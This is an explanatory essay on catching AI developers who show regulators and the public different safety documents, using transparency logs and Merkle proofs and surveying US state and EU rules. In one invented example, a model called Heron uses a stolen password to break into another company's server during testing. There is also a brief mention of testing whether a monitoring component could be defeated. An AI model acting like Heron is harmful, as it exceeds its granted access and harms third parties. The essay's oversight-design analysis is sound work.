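# Split views of AI safety documents: detecting when a lab tells regulators and the public different things

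## What a split view is, and what it would mean for safety documents

A split view, or equivocation, occurs when the keeper of a record shows different versions of it to different parties and presents each version as the one record. The term comes from work on transparency logs, which are public lists built so that outsiders can detect tampering. Web browsers rely on these logs to check the certificates that secure websites. Dahlberg, Pulls and colleagues (2018) apply the term in *Aggregation-Based Certificate Transparency Gossip* to any log that "serves different versions of itself". AI developers also keep records that several parties depend on, including accounts of their models' dangers, the tests they ran and the accidents they had, which they send to regulators, outside testers and the public. A developer could send a regulator one text and publish another under the same title, and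 neither the regulator nor the public would notice without comparing copies.

### The DigiNotar fraud and the logs that followed

When a browser connects to google.com, the site presents a certificate signed by a company called a certificate authority. The certificate states that a certain key belongs to a certain domain. In *Certificate Transparency* (2014), the Google engineer Ben Laurie pointed out that browsers trust several hundred authorities, and any of them can vouch for any domain. One bad authority, such as the Dutch company DigiNotar in 2011, therefore endangers every site.

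*Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) reconstructs the attack for the security firm Fox-IT. An intruder entered DigiNotar's outer network on 17 June, reached the segment with the certificate servers on 1 July and issued the first fraudulent certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar noticed on 19 July, revoked the fraudulent certificates it knew of and believed by the end of July that the incident was over. It had missed one that covered google.com's subdomains. Attackers used that certificate for weeks to intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 people, almost all of them in Iran, until someone posted it publicly on 28 August.

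The investigators identified 531 fraudulent certificates but could not say whether there were more. DigiNotar generally kept its log files on the same servers that the intruder had taken over, and the investigators found signs of tampering, so they could not rely on logs that looked clean. *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lists first among the major issues of the case that DigiNotar did not immediately report the attack to its customers or to the government. DigiNotar was bankrupt by 20 September.

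Two months later, Adam Langley's blog post *Certificate Transparency* (ImperialViolet, 2011) described a remedy that he and Laurie were working on. Under the scheme, also called Certificate Transparency, authorities enter each certificate in a public log, browsers refuse certificates that lack evidence of logging, and domain owners read the logs. A forger must therefore log a fake google.com certificate for browsers to accept it, and Google can then see it. The scheme has caught real cases, including one described in *Secure Logging Schemes and Certificate Transparency* (Dowling, Günther and colleagues, 2016). In September 2015, Google employees found certificates that Google had never requested for two of its subdomains, three days after a subsidiary authority of Symantec issued them.

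This assumes that the victim's browser and Google see the same log. A log operator who works with the forger can keep two versions. The victim's browser gets the version with the fake certificate and accepts the connection, while Google gets the version without it and sees nothing wrong. Laurie described this trick in 2014 and said that a log's users should check with each other that they have all seen the same version. *RFC 9162*, the 2021 revision of the standard by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, concedes that because of this gap users have to treat each log as a trusted third party, which the design was meant to avoid.

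In February 2026, still nobody had deployed a way to check that a log operator shows everyone the same list. Kong, James and colleagues, in *CTng*, counted six log operators and 13 organisations that run monitors at that time. Browsers typically require promises from two operators for each certificate, so a forger has to corrupt both, although a corrupt certificate authority can choose which two.

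### Hashes, checkpoints and the other tools

A hash is a short string that a fixed, public recipe produces from a text of any length. The same text always gives the same hash, and any change gives a different one. With SHA-256, a common recipe, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash, so two people can check that they have identical 200-page reports by comparing the 64-character hashes over the phone.

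Because any change to a file changes its hash, hashes can also differ for innocent reasons. In 2021 a single bit flipped in a certificate log called Yeti 2022, probably because of a hardware error or a cosmic ray, and the log became unusable, according to agwa.name's *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021). Similarly, a company that exports the same report to PDF twice can get two different hashes for the same words, so anyone who compares hashes first has to settle which exact file counts.

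A digital signature ties a text to the holder of a secret key. The signer computes it from the text and the key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If a developer signs a file that reads "version 4, 3 March" and someone changes the 3 to an 8, the check fails. A company would also find it hard to disown a file that carries its valid signature.

A commitment is a value, usually a hash, that someone publishes to fix a text without revealing it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, already publishes commitments for flaws its models find in open-source software. Publishing the details too early would help attackers, so the company lists a hash for each finding and releases the details once the disclosure window has closed. The list had 7,349 hashes on 2 November (Anthropic, 2026).

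A hash alone hides a text only if nobody can guess the text. Suppose a developer commits to the answer to "Did the model pass?" An outsider can hash "yes" and "no" and see which one matches. To prevent this, the developer adds random data, called a salt, to the text before hashing and keeps the salt secret until it releases the text.

A commitment also does not prove when it was made. Anthropic warns that the "date committed" on its list comes from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. That may be harmless for software flaws, but with a safety report, an outsider may need to know that the text existed before the model's release. The date must then come from a record that the company cannot change unnoticed.

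An append-only log is such a record. The operator can add entries at the end, but any change to an earlier entry leaves a trace. For example, a log might contain a safety framework, a model report and a revised framework. The operator uses a structure called a Merkle tree to compute one short value, the root hash, from all three. If the operator later alters the model report, the root hash changes.

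This helps only if outsiders keep old root hashes. A checkpoint, or signed tree head, is the operator's signed statement of the log's size and root hash at a given moment, such as "3 entries, root hash 7be1…, noon on 3 December 2026". If two people hold validly signed checkpoints that both give the log's size as three entries but have different root hashes, the operator has vouched for two different logs.

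In 2016 the certificate authority Izenpe got into that position by accident when it ran a test log under the same signing key as its production log. Edgecombe (2016), in *Izenpe test and production logs use the same key*, entered a certificate in the test log, received a valid signed promise of inclusion, and could not find the certificate in the production log more than a day later. Andrew Ayer replied on the same mailing list that Izenpe could no longer prove its log append-only, and that the whole system would be worthless if operators could explain away conflicting signatures by saying one came from another log. Izenpe admitted the mistake and shut down the test log, but Chrome still dropped the production log. Holding operators to their signatures even when the conflict is accidental seems right to me as a rule for evidence, though it means that a proven split view establishes what an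 operator signed but not why.

A monitor is a party that follows a log. It fetches each new checkpoint, downloads the new entries, checks that they produce the root hash in the checkpoint, and looks for entries that concern it. The usual example is a company that watches for certificates issued in its name. One monitor cannot catch a split view, because it sees only the log that the operator shows it. To catch one, at least two parties have to exchange checkpoints, which is called gossip.

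### The documents and their readers

None of these tools depends on certificates. Laurie and colleagues note that the same mechanism could log any kind of data, given a rule for what to admit. Four types of document matter most for an AI developer.

A safety framework is a developer's standing set of rules for which dangerous abilities it will test for, what results call for what safeguards, and who decides. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written by the evaluation group METR for a hypothetical company, has parts on monitoring after release, independent assessors and responsibility for risk inside the company. Regulators and the public read a framework to learn what the company has promised, and employees need it to know what to do.

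A model report covers one model's risks, tests and safeguards. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that, under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the developer submits this report to the regulator before release and updates it as the risks change. The public usually gets a system card instead. These documents can change quickly. Anthropic revised its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview one day after publishing it, removing a quotation that it had attributed to that model but that came from an older one.

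A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Engineers wrote safety cases for nuclear plants and railways long before anyone wrote them for AI. The readers are people whose job is to find flaws in the argument, such as internal reviewers, regulators and outside experts. Anthropic's risk report on Mythos Preview is close to a safety case, with a threat model followed by evidence about training and capabilities.

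That risk report also shows that a title and date aren't enough to identify a version of a document. The original and revised versions of Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) both have 7 April on the cover. The revision lists changes from 10 April, one of which clarifies that the company had tried to defeat one key component of its monitoring system and had not tested the full system. Readers with different versions therefore have different texts on an important point. Anthropic announced the change in the document itself, so this is an ordinary correction, but anyone who checks for split views will find many like it.

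An incident record describes what happened in a single event, who noticed it and when, and what the company did next. Engineers usually write the first account. Regulators may get a shorter one through the channels that the EU's code and California's SB 53 provide for reporting serious incidents, and the public may get a paragraph or nothing.

### Four kinds of inconsistency

People who complain of "inconsistent versions" can mean four different things. The examples here involve an invented developer, Tarnfield, and its invented model, Heron.

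- Version split: two audiences hold different texts of what the company presents as the same document. Tarnfield files "Safety Framework 2.1" with a regulator and promises in it to withhold any model that completes 20% of a test on pathogen design. In the "Safety Framework 2.1" on its website, the figure is 50%.
- Lawful difference: the public version has a redaction or summary that the rules allow. The regulator's copy of the Heron report quotes the prompts that defeated the safeguards, and the public copy has black bars there.
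- Contradiction: two different documents make claims that cannot both be true. According to the Heron report, outside testers spent six weeks with the final model. According to the safety case, no outsider had access to it before release.
- Omission: one audience, or every audience, never learns of a fact or incident. During a test in March, Heron used a stolen password to enter another company's server. An engineer wrote this up, and the account went no further.

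Comparing hashes reveals a version split immediately. It also flags lawful redactions, because a redacted file and the full file never have the same hash, so a checker who treats every mismatch as deceit will accuse companies that follow the rules. Someone has to verify that the public copy is the full copy minus only the permitted cuts. Hashes can't detect a contradiction between two documents, because every reader may hold identical copies of both and the conflict lies in what the sentences mean. With an omission, there may be no document to hash.

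Real cases will not always be this easy to classify. A company can black out a sentence that the rules do not allow it to hide, which makes the difference between the two texts unlawful. *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (Hof and Carle, 2017) describes another awkward case, an attack on software updates called a hidden version. The attacker properly logs a malicious update, offers it only to the victim, and immediately afterwards gives everyone else a clean update with a higher version number. Tarnfield could do the same by filing a weak framework 2.1 in the morning and publishing a stricter 2.2 in the afternoon. Because the two texts have different numbers, this is not quite a version split. A log would contain both entries, but someone would have to read it and ask why they came so close together.

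### Where the comparison is loose

Certificate logs work largely because browsers reject certificates that lack evidence of logging. Safety documents face no such check. A regulator could add one by rejecting any filing without proof of a log entry, which would probably be enough for frameworks and model reports, since a company has to submit those to somebody. It would do little for incidents. Certificate Transparency deals with omissions like DigiNotar's silence in July 2011 by making a secret certificate useless to the forger. A company doesn't need anyone to accept an incident, so keeping one secret has no consequences for the company until it leaks.

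Outsiders are also worse placed to spot a false entry. Google can recognise a google.com certificate that it never ordered, but few people outside a developer can tell whether a sentence in a model report is true. Eleos AI Research is an exception for some passages in the Mythos Preview system card, because Anthropic's changes to the card included correcting Eleos's findings to match the latest version of the group's own report. Only an employee could check most of the rest. Some of the documents are also confidential, so a public log could hold only cryptographic commitments to them, and a monitor could count the entries but not read them.

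The comparison with logs is weakest where it assumes a single record. A log operator is supposed to serve the same list to everyone, so two conflicting copies are misconduct by definition. An AI developer produces different documents for different audiences, such as a filing to a regulator, a page on its website, a confidential package for outside testers, and a briefing for its board. These documents are supposed to differ, and ordinarily nobody signs a statement that any two of them are the same. Before a checker can accuse a company of splitting a record, someone has to write down what each audience receives and which documents should match.

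## List what each audience receives and which differences the law allows

An audience may be entitled to a document's full text, a redacted version, a summary or nothing. As of December 2026, most of these entitlements come from California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, and the EU's AI Act, which has covered general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers can comply with the AI Act by following the EU's code of practice or in some other way. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the three states' laws, gives 1 January 2027 as the start date for both New York's RAISE Act and its Illinois counterpart.

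The state laws share most of their wording, including their definitions. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is large if its revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year, and most of the document duties apply only to large developers. The safety chapter of the EU code instead covers models with "systemic risk", which the AI Act ties to the capabilities of the most advanced models, so a model can need a report under the EU code but not under California law.

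The table shows what a large developer must give each audience if it has signed the EU code. The public row is based on the state laws, because the code requires developers to publish only summaries, and only where necessary.

| Audience | Safety framework | Model report | Assessment of risk from internal use | Incident report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Full text, minus permitted redactions | Summaries, minus permitted redactions | Nothing | Nothing on individual incidents |
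| California | Nothing beyond the public text | Nothing beyond the public text | Summary | Short report |
| New York (from 2027) | Nothing beyond the public text | Nothing beyond the public text | Summary | Short report |
| Illinois (from 2027) | Nothing beyond the public text (from 2028) | Nothing beyond the public text | Summary | Short report |
| EU AI Office | Full text | Full text, unless national security law requires redactions | No separate document; the model report covers the developer's own use | Detailed report |
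| Government test institutes | Nothing beyond the public text | Nothing beyond the public text | Nothing | Nothing |
| Investors | Nothing beyond the public text | Nothing beyond the public text | Nothing | Nothing |

The last two rows show only what the law entitles test institutes and investors to, and both often receive more. A test institute receives whatever it negotiates with the developer. Investors have rights under securities law, but the AI laws mostly don't cover them. For example, all three states exclude a fall in a company's share value from what counts as damage. To fill in these rows, a checker has to ask for the institute's contract and the investors' prospectus.

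SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal body. An agreement with a federal test institute could therefore lawfully keep something out of a document that California law would otherwise make public.

### California: public documents and private summaries

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a framework and, for each new model, a transparency report. The framework must cover ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the corresponding safeguards, the use of outside assessors and the response to incidents. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new text and a justification.

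Every frontier developer must publish the transparency report by the time it releases the model, and include basic facts such as the release date and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outsiders took part. A system card that contains this information is enough. A risk counts as catastrophic only if the model would foreseeably contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, by helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a serious crime or cyberattack without human oversight, or by escaping control.

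The developer may redact either document without anyone's approval if the redaction is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other law. It must describe "the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version and keep the unredacted information for five years.

A checker can use the developer's descriptions of its redactions to identify the permitted cuts, but the descriptions may be incomplete. The developer has to describe a redaction only as far as the reason for it allows, so it can leave a description vague or omit it if the description would help an attacker. The developer must also retain the unredacted "information", but a company could argue that keeping the facts in a database is enough. That would not let a checker recompute a hash, which requires the exact original file.

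A developer can more easily avoid describing what it removed by writing a summary that leaves it out. Suppose that Heron, the invented model from the previous section, passes eleven tests and fails the twelfth. If Tarnfield, its developer, writes up all twelve and blacks out the last result, it must describe the cut to readers. But the law requires only summaries, so Tarnfield can instead write that Heron "performed within expected limits across our test suite" and have no redaction to describe. The only remaining constraint is the ban on misleading statements.

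The Act does not require developers to send the state the unredacted version of either document. Officials read the same web page as everyone else. This makes it harder to show the state and the public different frameworks, but a developer could still do so by setting up its web server to send different files to different visitors.

Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries that the public never sees. These cover any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, meaning the company's own use of its models, including unreleased ones. By default, developers send a summary every three months, but they can set another reasonable schedule by notifying the office in writing. The office must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, as are the incident reports that developers file with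 the same office.

### The EU: full text for the regulator, a summary for the public

Under the EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025), the regulator gets much more than the public. Signatories give the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the European Commission, unredacted access to their framework within five business days of confirming it. Under Measure 7.7, they also give the office the model report by the time the model goes on the market. They may redact the report only if national security laws that apply to them require it.

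The report is far more detailed than anything California requires. It includes all test results relevant to the model's systemic risks, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and descriptions of the safety and security measures, including the limits of the safety measures. It also covers the company's plans for developing the model over the next six months. Outside evaluators can tell the AI Office directly what access they had. If Tarnfield's claim of six weeks of outside testing were false, the office would probably find out from the evaluators.

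Measure 10.2 sets out what the public receives. Signatories publish a summarised version of the framework and model report "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They may remove whatever would undermine their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The summary of a model report must include high-level descriptions of the risk results and the safeguards. A signatory need not publish a summary if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already passed assessment.

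A summary is harder to check than a redacted document, where a reader can see the cuts and compare the text around them. A summary is new text, and Measure 10.2 does not require the company to mark or explain what it left out. Someone with both versions has to judge whether the summary is fair, which is more a matter of opinion than whether a paragraph is missing.

Timing also produces innocent mismatches. Suppose Tarnfield confirms a materially changed framework, version 2.2, on Monday 1 March 2027. It must give the AI Office the new version by 8 March, but California law gives it until 31 March to publish. For about three weeks, the AI Office can legally hold 2.2 while the website still shows 2.1. Something similar can happen with model reports. If the AI Office considers a developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can file an interim report first and the full one up to 15 business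 days late. A checker who treats the interim report as the full one will find large but meaningless gaps.

The two systems also divide their documents differently. A signatory may cover several models in one model report if it cannot explain one without the others, and it may refer to earlier filings instead of repeating them. California calls for a transparency report with each new model, so one filing in Brussels may correspond to several transparency reports on the lab's website. The code requires a version number, a date and a list of changes with every update. A checker should record these for each copy.

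This applies only to companies that follow the code. The Commission still supervises a developer that complies with the AI Act in another way, but Measures 7.7 and 10.2 do not bind that developer, and its row in the table would need separate research.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. Its tools include requests for information, access to models and recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler (2026), a lawyer who represents model developers before the office, reports that it sent its first formal requests on 24 August. He contrasts them with the cooperative supervision that came before. Developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their duties under Article 55 of the AI Act, which covers risk assessment and incidents. The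 office has also opened a complaint tool and a whistleblower tool, so someone who finds two conflicting versions of a document can now report them.

### New York and Illinois

New York took most of its document rules from California. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which replaced the original text of the RAISE Act, requires the same two public documents, allows redaction on the same grounds and sets the same five-year retention period. It requires more detail in the framework, where a developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California requires a description of how it "approaches" them. Most companies will presumably write one framework that satisfies both laws. If a company writes two, a checker has to know that they are different documents before comparing them.

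The New York regulator is a new office inside the state's Department of Financial Services. Like its Californian counterpart, it gets confidential summaries of internal-use risk, but a developer that wants a different schedule needs the office's agreement. The office can also make rules, which, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), could include additional reporting or publication requirements that promote safety and transparency. That wording looks broad enough to let the office require developers to file a hash of each unredacted document, so New York might be able to add this check without a new law.

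The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, signed in July 2026, also follows California closely. It adds that the risk summaries in transparency reports must be machine-readable "to facilitate verification of model claims", which will make automated comparison easier. Its main addition is a yearly independent audit for large developers, starting in 2028. The Act also applies the 2028 date to the duty to publish a framework, though DLA Piper mentions it only for the audits. A company that publishes no framework in 2027 therefore breaks the law in California and New York but not in Illinois.

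### False statements and penalties

None of the American laws covered here makes it an offence merely to give two audiences different texts. But in the three states, a frontier developer may not make "a materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not make such a statement about whether it follows its own framework.

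The bans do not mention an audience, so as worded they cover a letter to a regulator or a presentation to investors as well as a web page. This matters for split views because the false copy may be the private one. For example, Tarnfield's framework 2.1 sets the threshold for withholding a model at 20% in the regulator's copy and 50% on the website. If the staff use 50%, the public text is accurate and the company has misled only the regulator. California's Attorney General could still argue that the regulator's copy contains a false statement about how Tarnfield manages catastrophic risk, but a court might hesitate to apply a Californian law to a document filed in Brussels.

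The two files show that Tarnfield gave two different accounts, but the Attorney General would also have to establish which one was false. That would probably require internal emails, or a past decision in which the threshold mattered.

All three laws excuse a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. If an employee uploads an old draft by mistake, the company acted in good faith, but whether it acted reasonably may depend on whether it has any procedure for checking uploads. The excuse gets much weaker if the company leaves the page unchanged after someone points out the mismatch. A checker who finds two versions should therefore tell the developer promptly and record the date.

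California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois allow $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The penalties also apply if a large developer does not follow its own framework or fails to publish a compliant document, which might include publishing one with unjustified redactions. Smaller frontier developers are forbidden to mislead people about catastrophic risk but face no fine under these laws for doing so.

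These amounts are small, since $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. SB 53 does not explain how to count violations, so a prosecutor might multiply the fine by treating each document or each false sentence as a separate violation. Even so, I doubt the fine itself would deter a large developer, though the publicity around a lawsuit might.

In each state, only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties. An outside monitor who finds a split view can publish the evidence or take it to the state, but cannot sue under these laws. The EU code has no equivalent ban on false statements, so the Commission has to rely on its powers under the AI Act.

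### Who holds both versions, and who may share them

The AI Office already has the full framework and model report, and it can compare them with the public versions on the developer's website. These include the versions published for California, so this EU office is the regulator best placed to catch a misleading Californian framework. But the code sets out what developers must do, and no measure in it requires the office to make the comparison.

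In California and New York, no public body routinely holds both the redacted and unredacted versions. The company keeps the unredacted information, and neither law expressly gives anyone a right to inspect it on request. The Attorney General could presumably obtain it in a lawsuit, but would first need a reason to sue, and the best evidence may be in the redacted text.

From 2028, an auditor in Illinois must get access to all unredacted versions of the materials that a developer publishes under the Act. The auditor will have a duty to use both the published and unredacted versions, because the audit covers compliance with the whole section on frameworks and reports, including the rules on redactions and false statements. An auditor can hardly assess whether a redaction was necessary without reading the redacted text.

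The auditor's independence has limits. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result, but the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The developer may also require the auditor to work on its premises and take no notes or copies. Applied strictly, such a rule could stop an auditor from writing down even the hash of the full document, so nobody could later confirm which text the auditor had read. These security protocols should make an exception for hashes.

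The auditor's findings then reach the state through the developer. The developer redacts the audit report, publishes the redacted copy with a summary, and sends the same redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. The Act nevertheless exempts unredacted audit reports "in the possession of" the Attorney General and the agency from freedom-of-information requests, so the drafters evidently expected that the state might obtain one.

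The auditor sees the full text behind the Illinois publication, and the AI Office sees the full text that the developer filed in Brussels. Both texts are supposed to be complete, but even with the audits, no rule requires anyone to check that they agree. A developer could deceive one regulator by making the two texts differ and publishing a version that matches both.

The regulators could close that gap by exchanging documents, but the rules on sharing differ:

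- California's Attorney General and Office of Emergency Services may pass incident reports and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. The list does not include the summaries of internal-use risk, or any foreign regulator.
- New York's office may send both incident reports and internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities" at its discretion, and must consider sending them to the state's Attorney General.
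- Illinois has a list much like California's for incident reports, and it also leaves out the internal-use summaries.
- The EU's AI Office must treat what developers send it as confidential under Article 78 of the AI Act, which protects trade secrets and other business information.

New York therefore has the most freedom to share what it receives. From January, a developer will send summaries of internal-use risk to both New York and California, and the two could differ. New York could forward its copy to California officials, who could compare them. California has no clear authority to send its copy to New York. Before anyone relies on this route, a lawyer should confirm that "other governmental entities" includes other states, since the Act does not define the phrase.

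Employees are often the only people who have seen every version. California protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer broke the law and report it to the Attorney General or a federal authority. A false statement about catastrophic risk would qualify. Illinois has similar protections, but the RAISE Act has none, according to DLA Piper. California's rule does not list foreign regulators as protected recipients, so an employee who knows that the filing in Brussels is false should get legal advice before using the AI Office's whistleblower tool.

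### How much should stay secret

Publishing the EU's model report could cause harm. A full account of a company's safeguards and their limits would help people who want to get around them, and samples from a test on weapons design could be dangerous. The company's plans for the next six months would interest competitors. California's legislators gave a similar reason for keeping incident reports and internal-use summaries from the public. They said disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

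Another reason for confidentiality is that it may encourage candour. If a company expects its report to reach journalists and plaintiffs, the argument goes, its lawyers will remove admissions of doubt and the regulator will learn less. The EU code tries to encourage honesty by stating that an incident report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The argument for confidentiality is plausible, but it relies on a prediction about how companies behave, and it could be used to justify almost any amount of secrecy.

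One argument against allowing redactions is that the developer decides what is a trade secret or a security risk, and it also has the most to lose from an embarrassing result. If nobody outside the company reads the redacted passage, the developer faces no consequences for a false justification. The public can also find mistakes that a small government office would miss, particularly when outside researchers know more about a test than the officials do. California's legislators found that not all developers were reporting consistently or sufficiently under the earlier voluntary system.

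These laws also rely more on disclosure than a conventional safety code would. Bailey (2026), in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier*, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. That seems reasonable, but a state that sets few rules of its own and relies on companies' disclosures needs some way to know that they are true. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe SB 53 as trusting companies to manage risks and disclose the evidence while government bodies verify their claims, but California currently has no such verification for redacted passages.

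Most of the reasons for secrecy concern attackers and competitors, and the Attorney General is neither. The state could hold the full text under the public-records exemption that already covers incident reports. The best objection is that every extra copy could be stolen, and a state office may be easier to break into than an AI company. That is a good reason to limit the number of full copies, but it doesn't justify barring all outside readers, especially when an auditor can read the text on the company's premises without taking a copy.

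California may be moving in that direction. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations on 18 November that would require independent testing and verification throughout a model's training, development and deployment. The recommendations are not law, but two bills that the governor has already signed would supply some of the people to do this work. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models for safety, and AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. If the legislature gave those auditors the access that Illinois has promised its auditors, they could read the redacted text without a full copy reaching a state office.

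## Enter every document in a log

From 2028, the EU's AI Office and an auditor in Illinois could use a log to check that a developer has shown them the same safety framework, without exchanging documents. The developer would log a hash of each document before sending the document to anyone, and each reader would compare the logged hash with the hash of their own copy.

### What an entry contains

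A reader can't tell from a bare hash which document it belongs to, who should have received it or whether a later version has replaced it, so each log entry needs seven fields. The table shows these fields for Safety Framework 2.1 from Tarnfield, the invented developer.

| Field | Example | What a checker uses it for |
|---|---|---|
| Document type | Safety framework | Finding the documents that should match |
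| Model and snapshot | All models | Tying a report to the exact model tested |
| Version number | 2.1 | Spotting two texts with one number |
| Date | 11 January 2027 | Comparing with legal deadlines |
| Audience | EU AI Office, public | Knowing who should hold this text |
| Hash of the text | 9c41… | Checking a copy |
| Hash of the version it replaces | 5e07… | Noticing a missing version |

The entry has to name the snapshot, which is one fixed state of a model, because developers often update a model without changing its name. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026), a design for a ledger of public participation in AI governance, calls for strict versioning of models and datasets to avoid the same ambiguity. In that ledger, an entry can also include the hash of the previous entry. The last field in the table does the same for each document separately. If the AI Office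 receives framework 2.0 and then 2.2, the entry for 2.2 includes the hash of 2.1, so the office can see that it missed a version.

The operator builds the log by hashing each whole entry, so every program has to write the fields, including the date, in the same order and format.

Tarnfield signs the entry so that it cannot later say the operator invented it. Tarnfield also supplies the date in the entry and could misstate it, so the operator records when it added the entry. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026), an internet standard for logging signed statements, warns that the order of entries need not match the order in which they were issued. A checker can conclude that a text existed by the time the operator logged it, but not that Tarnfield wrote it on the same day.

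The entry contains no confidential text, but its fields can still reveal sensitive information, such as the existence of an unannounced model when the entry is for a report on that model. Tarnfield could replace the model's name with a salted hash until release.

Nobody can delete an entry, even one that Tarnfield made by mistake. Hof and Carle faced this problem with Debian, a version of Linux whose maintainers sometimes have to remove a package because of its licence. In their design, the archive logs a signed notice of what it removed, when and why. A developer could withdraw a document in the same way.

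### Building the tree

Suppose that Tarnfield's log has eight entries:

1. Safety Framework 1.0
2. Safety Framework 2.0
3. Heron model report 1.0
4. Heron transparency report 1.0
5. Safety Framework 2.1
6. Heron safety case 1.0
7. Heron model report 1.1
8. An incident record

RFC 6962, the 2013 specification of Certificate Transparency by Laurie, Langley and Emilia Kasper, gives a recipe for turning such a list into one root hash. RFC 9162 has since replaced it but uses the same tree. The operator first puts a zero byte in front of each entry and hashes the result. This gives eight leaf hashes, L1 to L8. With ‖ meaning "followed by":

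L5 = SHA-256(0x00 ‖ entry 5)

The operator then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs, this time with a one byte in front:

A = SHA-256(0x01 ‖ L1 ‖ L2)

The operator joins L3 and L4 into B, L5 and L6 into C, and L7 and L8 into D. It then joins A and B into E, C and D into F, and E and F into the root hash, R.

```
                 R
            /         \
          E             F
        /   \         /   \
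       A     B       C     D
      / \   / \     / \   / \
     L1 L2 L3 L4   L5 L6 L7 L8
```

If entry 5 changes by one character, L5 changes, and so do C, F and R. The other hashes stay the same.

Without the zero and one bytes as prefixes, one root hash could stand for two different lists. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes long, so the input for A, two hashes joined together, would be a 64-byte string. An operator could present that string as a log entry, and its leaf hash would equal A. The same root would then fit both a list of eight real documents and a list of four meaningless strings. With the prefixes, a leaf and an inner node never have the same input.

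The list can have any number of entries. RFC 6962 splits a list of two or more entries at the largest power of two below its length, then splits each part the same way. For example, seven entries split into four and three, and the three split into two and one. The number of entries therefore determines the shape of the tree, so two programs with the same list always compute the same root.

### Proving that an entry is there and that nothing earlier changed

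The AI Office has received framework 2.1 and wants to know whether it is in the log. The office has the entry and the operator's checkpoint, which states that the log has eight entries and the root hash R. The operator sends an inclusion proof consisting of three hashes, L6, D and E. The office then does the following:

1. It computes L5 from the entry.
2. It joins L5 and L6 to get C.
3. It joins C and D to get F.
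4. It joins E and F, and checks that the result is R.

The office does not need to see the other seven documents, or even their entries. The operator would have to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash to pass off an unlogged text as a logged one.

The proof grows by about one hash each time the log doubles. In a log of 1,000 entries, enough for a hundred documents from each of ten developers, a proof needs at most ten 32-byte hashes, or 320 bytes. Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, built such a log for the actions of AI agents and measured proofs of 448 bytes, or 14 hashes, at 10,000 entries. Building the log also takes little computing power. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, built and signed a tree of 100,000 records in 97 milliseconds on an Apple M4 Pro.

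A consistency proof shows that nobody has changed, removed or reordered a log's earlier entries. Suppose the AI Office kept a checkpoint from when the log had four entries. Its root hash was E, which is computed from those four entries alone. To show that the eight-entry log still begins with them, the operator only needs to send F. The office hashes E and F together and gets R, the root of the eight-entry log.

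Most cases are slightly more complicated. If the office's old checkpoint covers six entries, its root came from joining E and C. The operator sends C, D and E. The office rebuilds the old root from E and C, then builds the new one from all three. By RFC 6962's formula, a consistency proof needs at most four hashes for an eight-entry log and at most eleven for a 1,000-entry log.

### A split view in the same tree

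Tarnfield now wants to show the AI Office a version of framework 2.1 with a 20% threshold and everyone else a version with a 50% threshold. Either the log's operator helps Tarnfield, or Tarnfield runs the log itself. The first four entries are the same for everyone, but at entry 5 the operator starts a second branch.

The AI Office sees an entry 5 with the hash of the 20% text, which has the leaf hash L5. Everyone else sees an entry 5 with the hash of the 50% text, which has the leaf hash L5\*. Entries 6 to 8 are identical in both branches. The different leaf hash changes the hashes above it to C\*, F\* and R\*, so the operator signs two checkpoints for a log of eight entries, one containing the root hash R and the other R\*.

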